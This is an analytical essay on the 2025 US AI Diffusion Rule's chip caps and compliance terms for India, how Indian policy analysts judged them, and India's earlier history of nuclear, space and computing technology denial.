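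The rule limited each American cloud company's Indian unit to 7 percent of its parent's worldwide computing power. KNN India noted that Microsoft had just announced a $3 billion investment in Indian cloud and AI infrastructure. Business Standard saw the limit as an opportunity for India, since the top global firms were each adding more than 100,000 chips a year, and at that rate one firm could have put at least 7,000 a year in India. But by April, the Carnegie Endowment found that the predominant view in India was that the rule would constrain what American companies could build there. Both readings are reasonable, because American firms would have built less in India than they wanted but would still have had an easier route than Indian firms to the same customers.

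The Indian design centres of Nvidia and AMD faced less risk than the coverage implied. The regulatory text reproduced by AGORA includes a licence exception for private companies that develop or manufacture advanced chips. The exception covered India, so engineers in Bengaluru or Hyderabad could have continued to receive the chips they worked on. The centres were at risk only indirectly, through lower sales for their parent companies. According to Hsiao, Indian chip designers faced a different problem because a separate American rule that same week set up a list of approved design firms, and those left off it might have trouble getting chips made by TSMC or Samsung.

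### Would the caps have bound?

On 16 January, *How US curbs on AI chip exports can hurt India* (Mathew, 2025) presented the Financial Express's explanation that the cap would not affect India because 50,000 chips was far more than the 10,000 the government initially wanted. That comparison is too simple, because some chips counted for more than others toward the cap, chips already in India did not count, and private companies would also have drawn on it.

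The government's purchases are the easiest part to estimate. CIOTechOutlook's *India Advances AI Mission with Indigenous Models and Enhanced GPU Power* (2025) reported that the 18,693 GPUs on offer in January included 12,896 H100s and 1,480 H200s. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same arithmetic speed, so both have a TPP of about 15,840. The 14,376 chips total 228 million TPP, or 29 percent of the country cap. The true share was probably a little lower, because MeitY's list shows that bidders also offered slower versions of both chips. If all of them had been the slowest type of H100, which has about a quarter less processing performance, the share would have been 22 percent.

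Most of these chips would not have counted toward the rule's cap, because the companies already had them. Agrawal (2025) reported in the Hindustan Times that the pool had settled at about 14,000 GPUs after some bidders declined to match the lowest prices. Yotta, E2E, Tata Communications and Amazon's Indian partners already had more than 10,000 of them, and Jio, CtrlS and others still had to buy about 4,000.

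The cut-off may have been even more generous than it looked, because chips that arrived in the first four months of 2025 probably would not have counted toward the cap. BIS was to count the chips it had licensed since the start of the year, and sellers did not need a licence for India until 15 May. BIS never had to rule on whether the earlier chips counted.

Seven providers added chips to the pool in a second round in May 2025, including Nvidia's newer B200s, according to ETV Bharat's *IndiaAI Mission Expands Compute Power, Foundation Model Development*. By March 2026 the pool had 38,231 chips, Lokmat Times reported. In February the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, had promised another 20,000 within weeks, according to Digital India's *India to Add 20,000 GPUs Beyond Existing 38,000* (2026).

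These totals count chips that companies had promised, and the number in use could be much lower. In mid-2025, when about 34,000 chips had been announced, Indian Infrastructure's *More than 17,000 GPUs installed under IndiaAI Mission* reported that a little over half were running. Inc42's *Over 17K GPUs Installed Under IndiaAI Mission* reported that one new provider, Cyfuture, had switched on 80 of its 1,184 chips.

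The estimates below assume that 10,000 chips were already in India and that the rest are new imports under ordinary licences. No full breakdown by chip type is public, so the table gives three cases. In the lowest case, 70 percent of the new chips match the H100 and the others are too weak to matter. This roughly follows the mix CIO Insider reported for the first round. In the highest case, every new chip is a B200.

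| New chips for the government pool | 70% H100s | All H100s | All B200s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 still to buy in February 2025 | 6% of cap | 8% | 18% |
| 28,000 by March 2026 | 39% | 56% | 129% |
| 48,000 with the promised 20,000 | 67% | 96% | 221% |

The B200 column is an upper limit, since providers were still offering many older chips. But the cap would have been tight by 2026 even with few B200s. If about 1,500 of the 48,000 new chips had been B200s and the rest H100s, the government pool alone would have used up the country's three-year allowance.

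Suppliers could have avoided much of this by using the exception for small orders, which did not count toward the cap. Ten suppliers each importing the full 1,700 H100s a year for three years would have brought in about 51,000, slightly more than the cap. Jio's purchase for the pool, 752 H200s and 268 of AMD's MI300X chips, would have fitted within one year's allowance if the rest of Reliance had not already used it. Yotta could not have relied on the exception, because its 8,192 H100s equalled nearly five years of small orders.

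Industry sources whom Hsiao cited put all the computing power in India in January 2025 at the equivalent of about 25,000 advanced GPUs, so the ordinary cap would have allowed the country to triple its stock by the end of 2027. Reliance's plans for Jamnagar were much larger. If each chip draws about 2 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, a one-gigawatt site holds 500,000 chips. If these were B200s, they would amount to 23 times the ordinary cap and 3.6 times the 2027 ceiling for an approved Indian company. Companies fill such sites in stages and often build less than they announce, so Reliance would not have needed all these chips by 2027. But the ordinary cap would have allowed enough chips for only about 43 megawatts of the site, with none left for anyone else.

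These figures depend on how BIS would have rated an H100. MP-IDSA argued that the regulation might require BIS to use Nvidia's higher advertised speed, which assumes "sparsity", a technique that lets a chip skip calculations involving zeros. That would double the TPP of each chip and cut the cap to about 24,950 H100s, fewer than the pool had added by March 2026. The argument is probably wrong because, as Lockwood explains in *peak FLOPS*, the chip does not do twice as much arithmetic when Nvidia doubles the figure. The US government's estimate that the small-order limit equalled about 1,700 advanced chips is also correct only if sparsity is not counted.

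Chandak's assessment therefore holds up fairly well. The caps would not have limited the government's programme in 2025, would probably have come close to doing so in 2026, and would have blocked private projects as large as Jamnagar unless Washington approved their owners. The Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* went further and concluded that Indian companies still had ways to get all the chips they needed. That was true of most, but a company building at gigawatt scale would have needed more chips than even the largest allowance permitted.

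### What approval would have cost

The heaviest compliance costs applied only to companies seeking approval as validated end users, but Reliance, Tata and Yotta could not get chips on the scale they were planning without that approval.

Sahu and Rao observed that FedRAMP High, the US security standard that approved companies had to meet, is routine for American cloud giants but could strain smaller Indian operators. The regulation also required yearly confirmation of compliance by an outside assessor that had US government accreditation and had already certified a cloud provider to the same standard, so an Indian company would probably have had to hire an American firm. BIS also barred windows in the main server areas and required either guards on patrol at all hours or an alarm system with a 15-minute response.

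The supply-chain conditions went beyond chips. Applicants had to stop depending on telecoms and surveillance equipment that the US Federal Communications Commission lists as a security risk, including equipment from Huawei and ZTE. They also had to tell BIS about joint ventures with companies from China and other embargoed countries. These conditions covered parents and subsidiaries as well as the data-centre business. Sahu and Rao thought this could complicate partnerships in other Indian industries that still rely on China. A conglomerate with a defence business might have had further trouble, because the rule barred ties to certain foreign militaries and India still makes some weapons jointly with Russia.

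One clause would have been harder on Indian companies than on Western ones. Applicants had to report any shareholding by investors from embargoed countries, and only companies whose shares traded mainly on an exchange in a tier-one country were exempt from reporting very small stakes. A company listed in Mumbai would have had to report even the smallest Chinese holding.

The regulation requires approved companies to keep records for five years, not the decade that Digital Terminal reported. The requirement to give BIS a list of current customers twice a year was more sensitive. Of the 190 projects that the IndiaAI Mission had approved by March 2026, 78 belonged to government bodies, according to Lokmat Times. If the suppliers to those bodies had become validated end users, they would have had to name them as customers to the US Commerce Department.

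## How Indian policy analysts judged the rule

Indian policy analysts disagreed about whether terms like these were worth accepting, partly because several had misread the chip limits.

### The case for not worrying

Pranay Kotasthane, deputy director of the Takshashila Institution, said in The Hindu's *What is U.S.'s new rule for exporting AI chips?* in January 2025 that the rule did "not seem to be a big deal". He thought large Indian data centres might apply for validated end user status to speed up their purchases, but "the bigger story" was that India was missing from the group of trusted allies and partners, probably because chips had leaked to Russia. His comments also appear in the Takshashila Institution's *Pranay Kotasthane quoted in The Hindu*. He distinguished how many chips India could buy from how far Washington trusted it, two questions that other writers tended to mix up.

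Analysts in the United States shared his guess about Russia. South Asia Times' *Why Was India Excluded from U.S. Access to Advanced AI Chips?*, a reprinted Voice of America report, quotes Bhaskar Chakravorti of Tufts University, who thought India's relationship with Moscow kept it out of the safest category. Scott Jones of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, mentioned reports that Indian companies had aided Russia's war, and a perception that India managed technology less tightly than some of the 18 top-tier countries. He called the exclusion a disappointment but "not a setback for India". Jones also noted that Jake Sullivan had been in New Delhi the week before, and said he would be very surprised if Sullivan had not told Indian officials what was coming. If he was right, that helps explain why those officials were so calm in January.

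The Hindu's article also wrongly put China, a tier-three country, in the same tier as India, which would have made the ranking far more insulting. The mistake probably came from confusing the rule with the older general validated end user programme, which was open only to those two countries. Kotasthane's remark that approved Indian companies could use the chips for military as well as civilian purposes, but not nuclear ones, also seems to describe that programme.

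In April, an executive at an American semiconductor firm gave the best reason to doubt Kotasthane on quantity, telling the Carnegie Endowment that India would soon exceed the 50,000-chip cap. The executive expected growing demand for next-generation chips to run AI agents and serve finished models to many users. The estimate that India would reach the cap with about 17,000 of these chips implies roughly 46,000 TPP for each, nearly three times that of an H100. Chip companies wanted the rule gone, so the executive had a motive to predict that India would exceed the cap, but the government's chip pool did grow quickly that spring.

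In May, analysts at Kotasthane's institute, the Takshashila Institution, repeated that the caps were far above Indian demand, but argued that the rule would have hurt India indirectly. Many foreign companies run offices in India, known as global capability centres, that do engineering, finance and research work for the parent. They warned that if these centres could not get chips because the country cap had run out, or had to seek permission for each purchase, companies might have moved their most advanced work to tier-one countries, and talent and investment would have followed.

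According to the same paper, Kotasthane argued that the rule was poorly designed because it broke Tinbergen's Rule, named after the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen, which says that a government needs a separate instrument for each goal. Washington was using export controls to keep its lead in AI, manage security risks, let American businesses go on selling abroad and pursue its foreign policy. The objection is weakened by the fact that the rule contained several instruments: caps for quantity, company approvals for security, and percentage limits that kept American data centres mostly in tier one. But the goals did conflict, because every large sale to India helped American business while moving computing power out of the places where Washington most wanted it.

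Ajay Shah, an economist at the research group XKDR Forum, argued in his Business Standard column *New restrictions on AI chips into India but growth remains unaffected* that neither the limit on chips nor the second-tier placement should trouble India much. He noted that India exported $341 billion of services in 2023–24. Over the previous six years, its IT services exports had grown by about 9 percent a year after inflation and other business services by about 12 percent, against less than 3 percent for goods. In his example, a client such as JP Morgan needs AI data centres somewhere, perhaps in the United States. Its staff in India, or engineers at an Indian firm such as Infosys, can connect to them and do well-paid work without any chips in India.

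Shah compared this to the software industry, which had built exports of $163 billion a year over three decades on Western processors, operating systems and databases. He said companies serving the Indian market could get around the caps by renting computing power from clouds abroad, importing fewer than 1,700 H100s a year, or running finished models on cheaper chips such as Nvidia's H20. The restrictions affected companies training large models, a field in which he thought India was largely absent. He wanted policy to focus on prosperity in a poor country and "not on pride".

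The rule left India more room to import cheaper chips than Shah suggested. Its text in the Federal Register (2025) applies the worldwide licence requirement to data-centre chips with a total processing performance of 4,800 or more, or 1,600 or more if their performance is high for their area. Below those thresholds, sellers needed a licence only for certain countries, and India was exempt as a member of Country Group A:5, which it had joined in 2018. India could therefore have imported any number of chips with up to about 30 percent of an H100's performance, as long as that performance was not too high for their area.

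However, he was wrong about the limits for large data centres, and the error affects his conclusion. He wrote that Tata Communications, Larsen & Toubro, E2E Networks, Yotta, CtrlS and Jio together faced a limit of 100,000 chips a year, rising to 320,000 in 2027. As Sahu and Rao recognised, the limits were cumulative and applied to each approved company separately.

Shah's version allows the six companies about 690,000 H100s over three years, if the rule's figure of 270,000 is used for 2026. The actual limit would have been about 1.9 million if all six had won approval. If only one had, its limit would have been about 320,000, and the other five would have shared the ordinary country cap of 50,000. If none had, all six would have shared that cap. The limits were therefore large compared with Indian usage, as Shah said, but only if Washington approved several companies.

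Shah's export argument does not depend on those numbers, but it does require Indian engineers to have access to chips abroad. The 2025 rule did not restrict this access, but Washington could have done so later. Shah also assumed that foreign clients would keep paying Indian staff for work that AI systems may learn to do. If they stop, India will have more reason to want its own AI companies, and limits on training chips would matter more than he acknowledged. But for the next few years, he was probably right about most service exporters. The capability centres that worried Takshashila could mostly have used chips in their parent companies' data centres overseas.

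### The rule as a bargain

Kotasthane's colleagues Satya Shoova Sahu and Ashwin Prasad Rao took the limits more seriously and advised India to work within them. In their explainer of 31 January, they wrote that the framework "generously rewards alignment with U.S. strategic interests". They argued that India should first seek validated end user approval for its strategic AI projects, because that was the main way to prove itself a reliable partner. They also advised it to negotiate government assurances through iCET and the Quad, a grouping of India, the United States, Japan and Australia, and to help Indian AI companies pay to meet the security standards Washington required.

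Sahu and Rao also raised a practical problem that other commentators overlooked. Because BIS set the allowance in total processing performance (TPP), not number of chips, the Indian government and industry would have had to convert every purchase into TPP and keep a running total to know how much was left. Sahu and Rao thought India did not yet have the regulatory capacity to do this in real time.

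The limits looked generous to the analysts partly because they compared them with Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI and then the largest publicly known AI cluster. They pointed out that 320,000 H100s, the 2027 ceiling for one approved company, would make a cluster three times its size. But Colossus was already running in January 2025, and BIS had set the ceilings to stay about a generation behind the most advanced developers. An Indian cluster that reached the limit in 2027 would therefore have been competing with much larger machines.

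Sahu and Rao accepted that companies building data centres under American approval would tie themselves to American hardware and software, and that switching later to an alternative such as China's Huawei would be costly and impractical. For the long term, they recommended that India lay the foundations for open hardware based on RISC-V, a free, public instruction set (the basic list of commands a processor can carry out). Chip designers who use it do not need a licence from Intel or Arm.

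Using RISC-V would not have let India avoid the rule. The Federal Register text covers graphics chips, neural processors, custom accelerators and other types according to their performance, whatever instruction set they use. US jurisdiction also reached many foreign-made chips, so a RISC-V chip designed in India, made in Taiwan and as fast as an H100 would generally have faced the same limits when shipped to an Indian data centre. Open designs might make India less dependent on particular companies, but its dependence on factories and their equipment mattered most under the rule. In May the Takshashila Institution called it "highly unlikely" that India could rapidly develop advanced AI chips on its own, because the country relied so heavily on foreign software and machinery.

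It is also unclear how much India could have gained by bargaining. CSIS compared the three tiers to first class, coach and no ticket, and said a country in coach could get more chips but could not move up to first class. India could have given every assurance Washington asked for, doubled its ordinary cap and still been in tier two. Richard Rossow, who follows India at CSIS, was more optimistic, telling Voice of America that he imagined India would be on the short list for exemptions above the standard cap. Washington dropped the rule before either view could be tested.

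Nasscom's newsletters didn't cover the rule, but its Responsible AI Lead, Raj Shekhar, attacked it in a commentary for ORF America, the Washington affiliate of the Observer Research Foundation, a large Indian think tank. He proposed a much broader exchange, in which the United States would give countries like India and Brazil AI infrastructure and help with applications. In return, it could ask for cooperation on AI safety, agreements to share data across borders, duty-free entry for American AI products, sites for research and manufacturing, and even help with unrelated goals, such as reducing dependence on Chinese imports. Shekhar presented this as advice to Washington, but to New Delhi it would have looked like a list of concessions. Some of them, especially on data and tariffs, would have been harder to make than the assurances in the rule.

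Shekhar was also offended by the ranking. He objected that India faced restrictions "despite being a member of the Quad" and a strong strategic partner. India was the only Quad country outside the top tier. But Shekhar accepted that the United States might reasonably restrict countries that helped Russia or China get around its controls, if it had evidence. He did not mention the Mumbai drug company's server exports to Russia, which were legal in India but were the sort of evidence he asked for.

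### Control from Washington

In a brief for MP-IDSA dated 25 February 2025, Meghna Pradhan worried more about who would control the chip supply than about immediate shortages. She accepted that most tier-two countries needed fewer chips than the rule allowed, which gave them some leeway. But she expected the tiers to concentrate large AI clusters in countries that Washington preferred and to steer the chip market toward them. Other countries would have to align their security policies and export controls with Washington's to get more chips. She thought the pressure might speed up domestic chip development in restricted countries, though she put India years behind the United States, South Korea and Taiwan.

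India already depended on American chips and would have done so without the rule, but the rule made its access subject to a government's decisions as well as a company's. Pradhan also doubted that Washington could enforce its controls, because Chinese buyers had used shell companies to get chips and the Chinese firm DeepSeek had built a strong model with comparatively limited resources. If the controls worked that poorly in China, they would probably have constrained the rest of the world less than her argument implies.

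Her most specific claim was that the country cap might be only half as large as generally thought. She had noticed that commentators disagreed about how many chips 790 million TPP represented. The US think tank RAND had counted about 50,000 H100s, while an article in The Diplomat had given the same number of A100s, an older and much slower Nvidia chip. The Diplomat's figure was wrong. An A100 performs about 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which makes its TPP about 5,000 and the cap about 158,000 A100s.

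Pradhan thought that RAND was probably wrong too. Nvidia advertises the H100 at about 990 trillion operations a second in ordinary use and 1,979 trillion with sparsity, which assumes that the chip can skip two of every four values because they are zero. Lockwood derives the lower figure from the chip's design. Each of its 528 tensor cores, the units that do the matrix arithmetic, performs 512 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, or 1,024 operations. At 1.83 billion cycles a second, that makes about 989 trillion operations.

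The regulation tells exporters to use the highest speed the manufacturer claims, and Pradhan concluded that this meant the higher figure. She calculated a TPP of 31,664 per chip, which put the country cap at about 24,950 H100s, and she reduced the ceilings for approved companies in the same way.

Technical note 3 to entry 3A090, the export classification for advanced chips, rules out Pradhan's reading. It states that when a chip can process both sparse and dense matrices, its TPP is the value for dense ones, "without sparsity". The Federal Register prints it directly below the note she relied on. RAND's count was therefore right. If the 10,000 chips the government first wanted were all newly imported H100s, they would have taken up 20 percent of the cap, not the 40 percent her reading implies. Her warning that the formula was ambiguous was mistaken on this point, but her concern about American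 control does not depend on the calculation.

By July, after the rule's withdrawal, Pradhan thought Washington was moving from country tiers toward a system based on intelligence about diversion. She thought countries that prevented or reported leaks might get relatively free access under this system (Kashmir Convener, *From Diffusion to Discretion*, 2025, a repost of her analysis).

*Behind New US AI Diffusion Rules*, an essay by a New Delhi economist that the Secretariat published a month or two after the rule, is angrier and less accurate. The economist argued that the rule would cement American supremacy in AI and called it ironic that India was in tier two despite iCET. The economist also feared that Indian companies would lose access to computing power owned by tier-one firms, to OpenAI's services and to Meta's Llama models, on which many Indian start-ups build, and that talented engineers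 would then leave for tier-one countries.

Much of this was wrong. The rule did not ban Indian companies from renting foreign computing power, and American cloud companies could still build data centres in India within the rule's limits. Its controls on models covered only closed weights, so they did not apply to Llama, whose weights Meta published for anyone to download. Nor did they affect start-ups that sent queries to OpenAI's servers, since those start-ups never received the weights.

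The essay is better on politics. The writer argued that because Washington had not clearly defined what put a country in tier one or tier two, a new administration could use the tiers to reward or pressure countries. It could also grant or withhold approvals for individual companies to win other concessions. That is a fair reading, given how vague the tests for tier one were. The writer also thought Trump was very likely to keep the policy in some form because it gave him leverage, but his administration announced in May that it would withdraw the rule.

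The Secretariat's writer also suggested that Washington still saw India as a defiant state, perhaps because it had developed nuclear and space technology under embargo. That is hard to reconcile with India's place among trusted export destinations since 2018.

### Quantity and rank

Some analysts complained that India would get too few chips, or would get them late and at a higher price. Others complained that Washington had ranked India below countries that India regarded as its peers. A higher cap on chips would have satisfied the first group but done little for the second.

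Of nine Indian commentaries, five are mainly about quantity or access: Sahu and Rao's explainer, Pradhan's brief, The Secretariat's essay and two opinion pieces. The first opinion piece, *TIME FOR INDIA TO BREAK OUT OF AI SLUMBER*, from the Financial Express via Magzter, warns of higher costs, delays and less technological self-reliance. The second seems to have appeared in The Hindu. Legacy IAS's summary of it for exam candidates, *Implications of the AI Diffusion Framework*, lists its concerns as limited computing capacity, lost American investment and a brain drain.

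Three of the nine assessments, including Kotasthane's and Shekhar's, are mainly about rank or trust. The third, *In the face of Washington's tech shenanigans, New Delhi should choose collaboration*, published by India's World after the repeal, said India's placement had shown that the United States would put its technological lead ahead of empowering its partners. Shah's, the ninth, made no serious complaint of either kind.

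Quantity was therefore the more common complaint. The Carnegie Endowment reported in April that the predominant Indian view was also about supply, as were Ashok Chandak's objections on behalf of the chip industry. But nine commentaries are a small sample, and several raised both quantity and rank. The Secretariat and Hindu pieces, for example, both argued that tier two contradicted India's partnership with the United States. Including those that raised both issues, at least five of the nine mentioned rank.

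Pradhan and The Secretariat's writer based some of their complaints about shortages on errors about sparsity, Llama and foreign clouds. Takshashila's analysts expected no shortage but still objected that the controls treated tier-two countries "as followers and not partners". In 2026, after the caps had ended, Just Security, an American law and policy journal, still described India's partnership with the United States as "something in between", a status that limited its access and slowed its export licences.

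## Comparisons with earlier technology denials, nuclear and otherwise

Some Indians resented the second-tier placement, and a few writers recalled earlier technology denials when the AI Diffusion Rule appeared. From 1974 until the 2000s, the United States and its partners refused to sell India much nuclear equipment, rocket technology and computing power, or sold it weaker versions under supervision. The writers disagreed about what that history had taught India.

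### The 1974 test and the suppliers' group

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device at Pokhran, in the Rajasthan desert. Hibbs (2024), in *Will India and Pakistan Ever Join the Nuclear Suppliers Group?*, traces the plutonium to a Canadian-supplied reactor that used heavy water from the United States. Both countries had made their sales for peaceful purposes, and India called the explosion peaceful too. But four years earlier the State Department had told its embassy in India that it would regard developing such a device as "tantamount to development of nuclear weapons".

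In 1975 seven exporting countries, including the United States, Canada and the Soviet Union, responded to India's 1974 nuclear test by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for nuclear trade. Its members restricted sales to India and Pakistan, especially sales of equipment for enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel.

India was also outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which it had decided in 1968 not to sign. The treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only those that exploded a device before 1 January 1967. China had done so in 1964, but India did not until 1974, so it could join only by giving up its weapons. Until 1992, the suppliers could sell India a reactor if international inspectors had access to that reactor. That year, at American urging, they began to require inspections of all a country's nuclear material, which India could not accept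 while it had a weapons programme.

### Supercomputers and rocket engines

In the mid-1980s India tried to buy an American supercomputer, which it eventually used for weather forecasting. The Christian Science Monitor reported that India wanted the latest models. N. Seshagiri, who headed the government's computer development, dismissed the older technology that some US officials were more willing to sell. If the Americans were throwing it into the garbage, he said, "we're not going to pull it out".

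According to the Los Angeles Times' *India Gets OK to Buy Advanced U.S. Computer*, the US government thought the dual-processor Cray XMP-24 too sophisticated to release to India. The two governments settled on a less powerful system in October 1987, days before Prime Minister Rajiv Gandhi was due in Washington.

A member of the Rajya Sabha (1987) asked the following month why India was settling for an inferior computer. K. Natwar Singh, a minister of state for external affairs, replied that the smaller XMP-14 "meets India's needs" and used the same processors as the larger model. He added that the two governments would consult regularly so that American exports kept up with new technology and India's growing capability. An unnamed official made much the same argument about the chip caps in January 2025.

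According to Martin and Raghuram's *Fray over Cray* (1996), the United States sold India the Cray XMP "grudgingly", under strict conditions, and kept it under direct American security at a weather centre in New Delhi until 1994. Washington refused India another Cray around 1989. By then the Indian government had set up its own supercomputer developer, C-DAC, which completed its first machine, PARAM, in 1991.

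The dispute over rocket engines was more bitter. Cryogenic engines, which burn liquefied hydrogen and oxygen, give a rocket the extra power it needs to put heavy satellites into high orbits. In 1991 the Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) agreed to buy two of them, with the technology to make more, from the Soviet space agency Glavkosmos. The United States objected under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among supplier countries to limit the spread of missiles that could carry nuclear warheads. India said it wanted to launch commercial satellites. The Christian Science Monitor's *Indo-Russian Space Deal Draws US Ire* quotes a former Indian foreign secretary, S. K. Singh, asking who the Americans were to say that "they will have missiles and nobody else will".

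On 11 May 1992 the United States imposed two-year sanctions on both space agencies. The sanctions banned licensed exports to the agencies, imports from them and US government contracts with them, according to a government text kept by the Federation of American Scientists. Washington offered to consider a waiver if they cancelled the deal. Russia gave way in July 1993, after the United States made a share of the commercial launch market and a part in building a space station conditional on its compliance. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Russians Up in Arms About Cancellation of Rocket Deal*, Russia would still supply finished engines but would transfer no more technology.

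FlightGlobal reported that India received a renegotiated deal for seven engines and sped up work on its own engines. Almost half of its $330 million space budget for 1995–96 went to the rocket that would use them. An Indian-built cryogenic stage first flew successfully in January 2014, more than 20 years after Russia backed out.

The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026) quotes S. Chandrashekhar, who worked at ISRO headquarters at the time, as saying that the deal "clearly violated" the missile rules and that US law made sanctions inevitable. He had also expected Moscow to give in to American pressure, but said that "no one in ISRO was willing to listen".

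### Computer tiers and the 1998 sanctions

The closest precedent for the AI Diffusion Rule dates from the mid-1990s, when the Clinton administration sorted countries into four tiers according to how powerful a computer American companies could sell them without a licence. India was in the third tier, with China, Pakistan and Russia, one step above the countries under embargo.

A 1998 defence law made it hard to remove India from "Computer Tier 3". Telangana Today's *Legislation introduced in US House to remove high-tech export barriers to India* (2023) reported that India was still in the tier in September 2023. US exporters needed government authorisation to sell India high-performance computers above certain specifications, and the president had no power to remove India from the tier. Two members of Congress introduced a bill to do so. By then, a tier system for computers had applied to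 India for more than 25 years.

In May 1998 India carried out five more nuclear tests and declared itself a nuclear-weapon state. According to *Navigating Export Controls in U.S.-India Relations* (Jaishankar, 2025), the United States suspended defence sales, denied the Indian government credit and loans, and refused visas to Indian scientists. Dhruva Jaishankar, who is the foreign minister's son and heads the think tank ORF America, writes that by the late 1990s about a quarter of American exports to India by value needed a licence.

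### Jaswant Singh's argument

India's best-known reply came that autumn from Jaswant Singh, then an adviser to Prime Minister Atal Bihari Vajpayee on defence and foreign affairs. In *Against Nuclear Apartheid*, Singh (1998) argued that every country's security interests are equally legitimate, so the world should either abolish nuclear weapons for everyone or accept that every country has the same claim to the security these weapons give. He listed Indian proposals going back to 1954, including a test ban, a non-discriminatory treaty and a phased programme of elimination, and said that the nuclear powers had rejected most of them.

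Singh then had to explain why India had tested again after 24 years of restraint. He argued that the rules had become permanent. The NPT was originally due to run for 25 years, but in 1995 its members extended it indefinitely. Singh wrote that India could have kept its nuclear option open, without building an arsenal, if the world had not formally legitimised other countries' weapons. In 1996 the negotiators of a test-ban treaty added a clause that kept it from entering into force unless India and 43 other countries signed. Singh called the clause coercive. He was especially angry that China had insisted on it, because China was supplying Pakistan's nuclear programme.

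Jaswant Singh used the phrase "nuclear apartheid" to describe who had nuclear protection and who did not. He wrote that four nuclear powers covered the countries "from Vancouver to Vladivostok", that the American umbrella extended to Japan, South Korea and Australasia, and that China had its own weapons. Only Africa and southern Asia were left out. If deterrence worked in the West, he asked, why would it not work in India?

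Singh did not want to abolish the ranking at once. In the last part of his essay, headed "Join the Club", he declared that India was already a nuclear-weapon state and that this was not "a status for others to grant". He also offered to formalise a voluntary halt to testing. His claim that India violated no international agreement with its 1974 nuclear test is a weak point. Hibbs, citing declassified American documents, writes that the agreement under which the United States supplied the heavy water expressly ruled out such a use. The suppliers therefore had a practical reason to distrust India, whatever one thinks of the treaty.

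### How the restrictions eased

The United States had removed most of the 1998 sanctions by 2000. George W. Bush's administration went much further, partly because it saw India as a counterweight to China. In 2005 the two governments announced a civilian nuclear agreement, and in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, under American pressure, exempted India from the rules it had created in response to India's own test. *U.S.-India Tech Partnership Through the Lens of U.S. Export Controls* (Bhandari 2024) reports that the share of US exports to India that needed a licence fell from 25 percent in 1999 to 0.1 percent in 2008. In 2018 the United States gave India the trade status that put it in Country Group A:5.

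India also changed its position. According to Hibbs, it condemned the Nuclear Suppliers Group for three decades, then applied to join in 2016. Its policymakers had to explain to the public why they wanted membership in what India had long considered an unjust cartel. Between 2016 and 2018, India entered the three other main export-control groups, including the Missile Technology Control Regime, which Washington had invoked to stop the engine deal.

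Bhandari found that trade under the status India gained in 2018 came to only about $7.7 million in 2022. India is still outside the Nuclear Suppliers Group, because China will not approve its membership unless Pakistan also has a way to join.

On 15 January 2025, the day the AI Diffusion Rule appeared in the Federal Register, the United States took three Indian nuclear organisations off its Entity List, which names foreign bodies that American exporters need special licences to supply. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Commerce Makes Revisions to the Entity List to Strengthen U.S. National Security* (2025) names them as Indian Rare Earths, the Indira Gandhi Atomic Research Center and the Bhabha Atomic Research Center, whose scientists built India's 1974 nuclear device. The stated purpose was to reduce barriers to joint work on energy. In the same announcement, BIS added 11 Chinese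 entities, ten of them for AI research that helped China's military.

The Wire reported that Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, had announced the delisting in New Delhi on 6 January. The timing was probably a coincidence, but anyone in India who wanted to present the chip caps as a return to nuclear-era restrictions had to explain why Washington was lifting some of the last of those restrictions at the same time.

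### Who made the comparison in 2025

HCL founder Ajai Chowdhry made the comparison most directly. In a statement in DQIndia's *US imposing restrictions on import of GPUs to India*, he wrote that the limits brought "the old licensing regime" back to haunt India. They reminded him of the controls on space and atomic energy, which India had overcome because its engineers created their own technology. He worried that China and the rest of the West would add their own restrictions, and that a ban on chipmaking machines would end India's semiconductor plans. He wanted India to protect itself against future sanctions by designing its own chips with RISC-V technology from the Indian Institute of Technology in Madras.

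In The Secretariat's essay, a New Delhi economist also recalled the nuclear and space embargoes and said that India had developed its own capacity in both fields, but did not recommend doing the same for chips. The rest of the essay is about the costs to American companies and what Trump might do with the rule.

*India needs a strategy reboot after US AI controls* (Poch, 2025) groups the 2025 rule with earlier refusals of civilian nuclear reactors and cryogenic rocket engines, as a reason to question whether the United States would really help India build up its technology. It still recommends working with Washington, by negotiating a bilateral arrangement that would let companies from both countries cooperate without regulatory obstacles. East Asia Forum, an Australian policy site, first published the essay, and Khmer Post Asia reposted it on 5 March. The byline comes from the repost and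 may not be the original author's, so it is unclear whether the writer is Indian.

In *US tech curbs and China's AI success hold lessons for us*, a Mint column published on 29 January 2025, Rahul Matthan argued that denial regimes often make countries more self-reliant and that India should develop its own technology too. His main example was China, not India's nuclear programme. He also wrote that the American law against TikTok had sent more than 700,000 users to another Chinese app within two days.

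Lokendra Sharma and Ashwin Prasad drew nearly the opposite lesson in India's World, after the Trump administration dropped the rule. They thought export controls would return in other forms, and mentioned proposals in Washington to build controls into the chips themselves. They cited India's experience of technology denial and urged the country to "double down on international tech collaboration" and build basic strengths "while it still can".

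| Speaker | What they compared the rule with | What they wanted India to do |
|---|---|---|
| Ajai Chowdhry, in DQIndia | Controls on space and atomic energy | Design its own chips |
| Rahul Matthan | Denial regimes, mainly China's experience | Develop its own technology |
| The Secretariat's economist | Nuclear and space embargoes | No clear recommendation |
| Poch | Civilian reactors and cryogenic engines | Negotiate a bilateral arrangement |
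| Sharma and Prasad, in India's World | India's experience of denial regimes | Collaborate more with other countries |

Outside India, MERICS, a German institute that studies China, compared Washington's new caution about AI computing power with its handling of nuclear technology during the Cold War.

Web searches found no Indian use of Singh's phrase "nuclear apartheid", or of "AI apartheid" or "technology apartheid", in connection with the rule. Searches for "discriminatory" found no one in India applying that word to the rule between January and May 2025. These searches could easily have missed television debates, social media, paywalled articles and newspapers in Indian languages. But Indians had used this vocabulary for decades, and if it had been common in the English-language debate, the searches should have found at least a few examples. Officials said little about the rule in Parliament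 and did not mention the history there. Comparisons with Pokhran did appear in June 2026, over the cut-off of Anthropic's models, which a later section covers.

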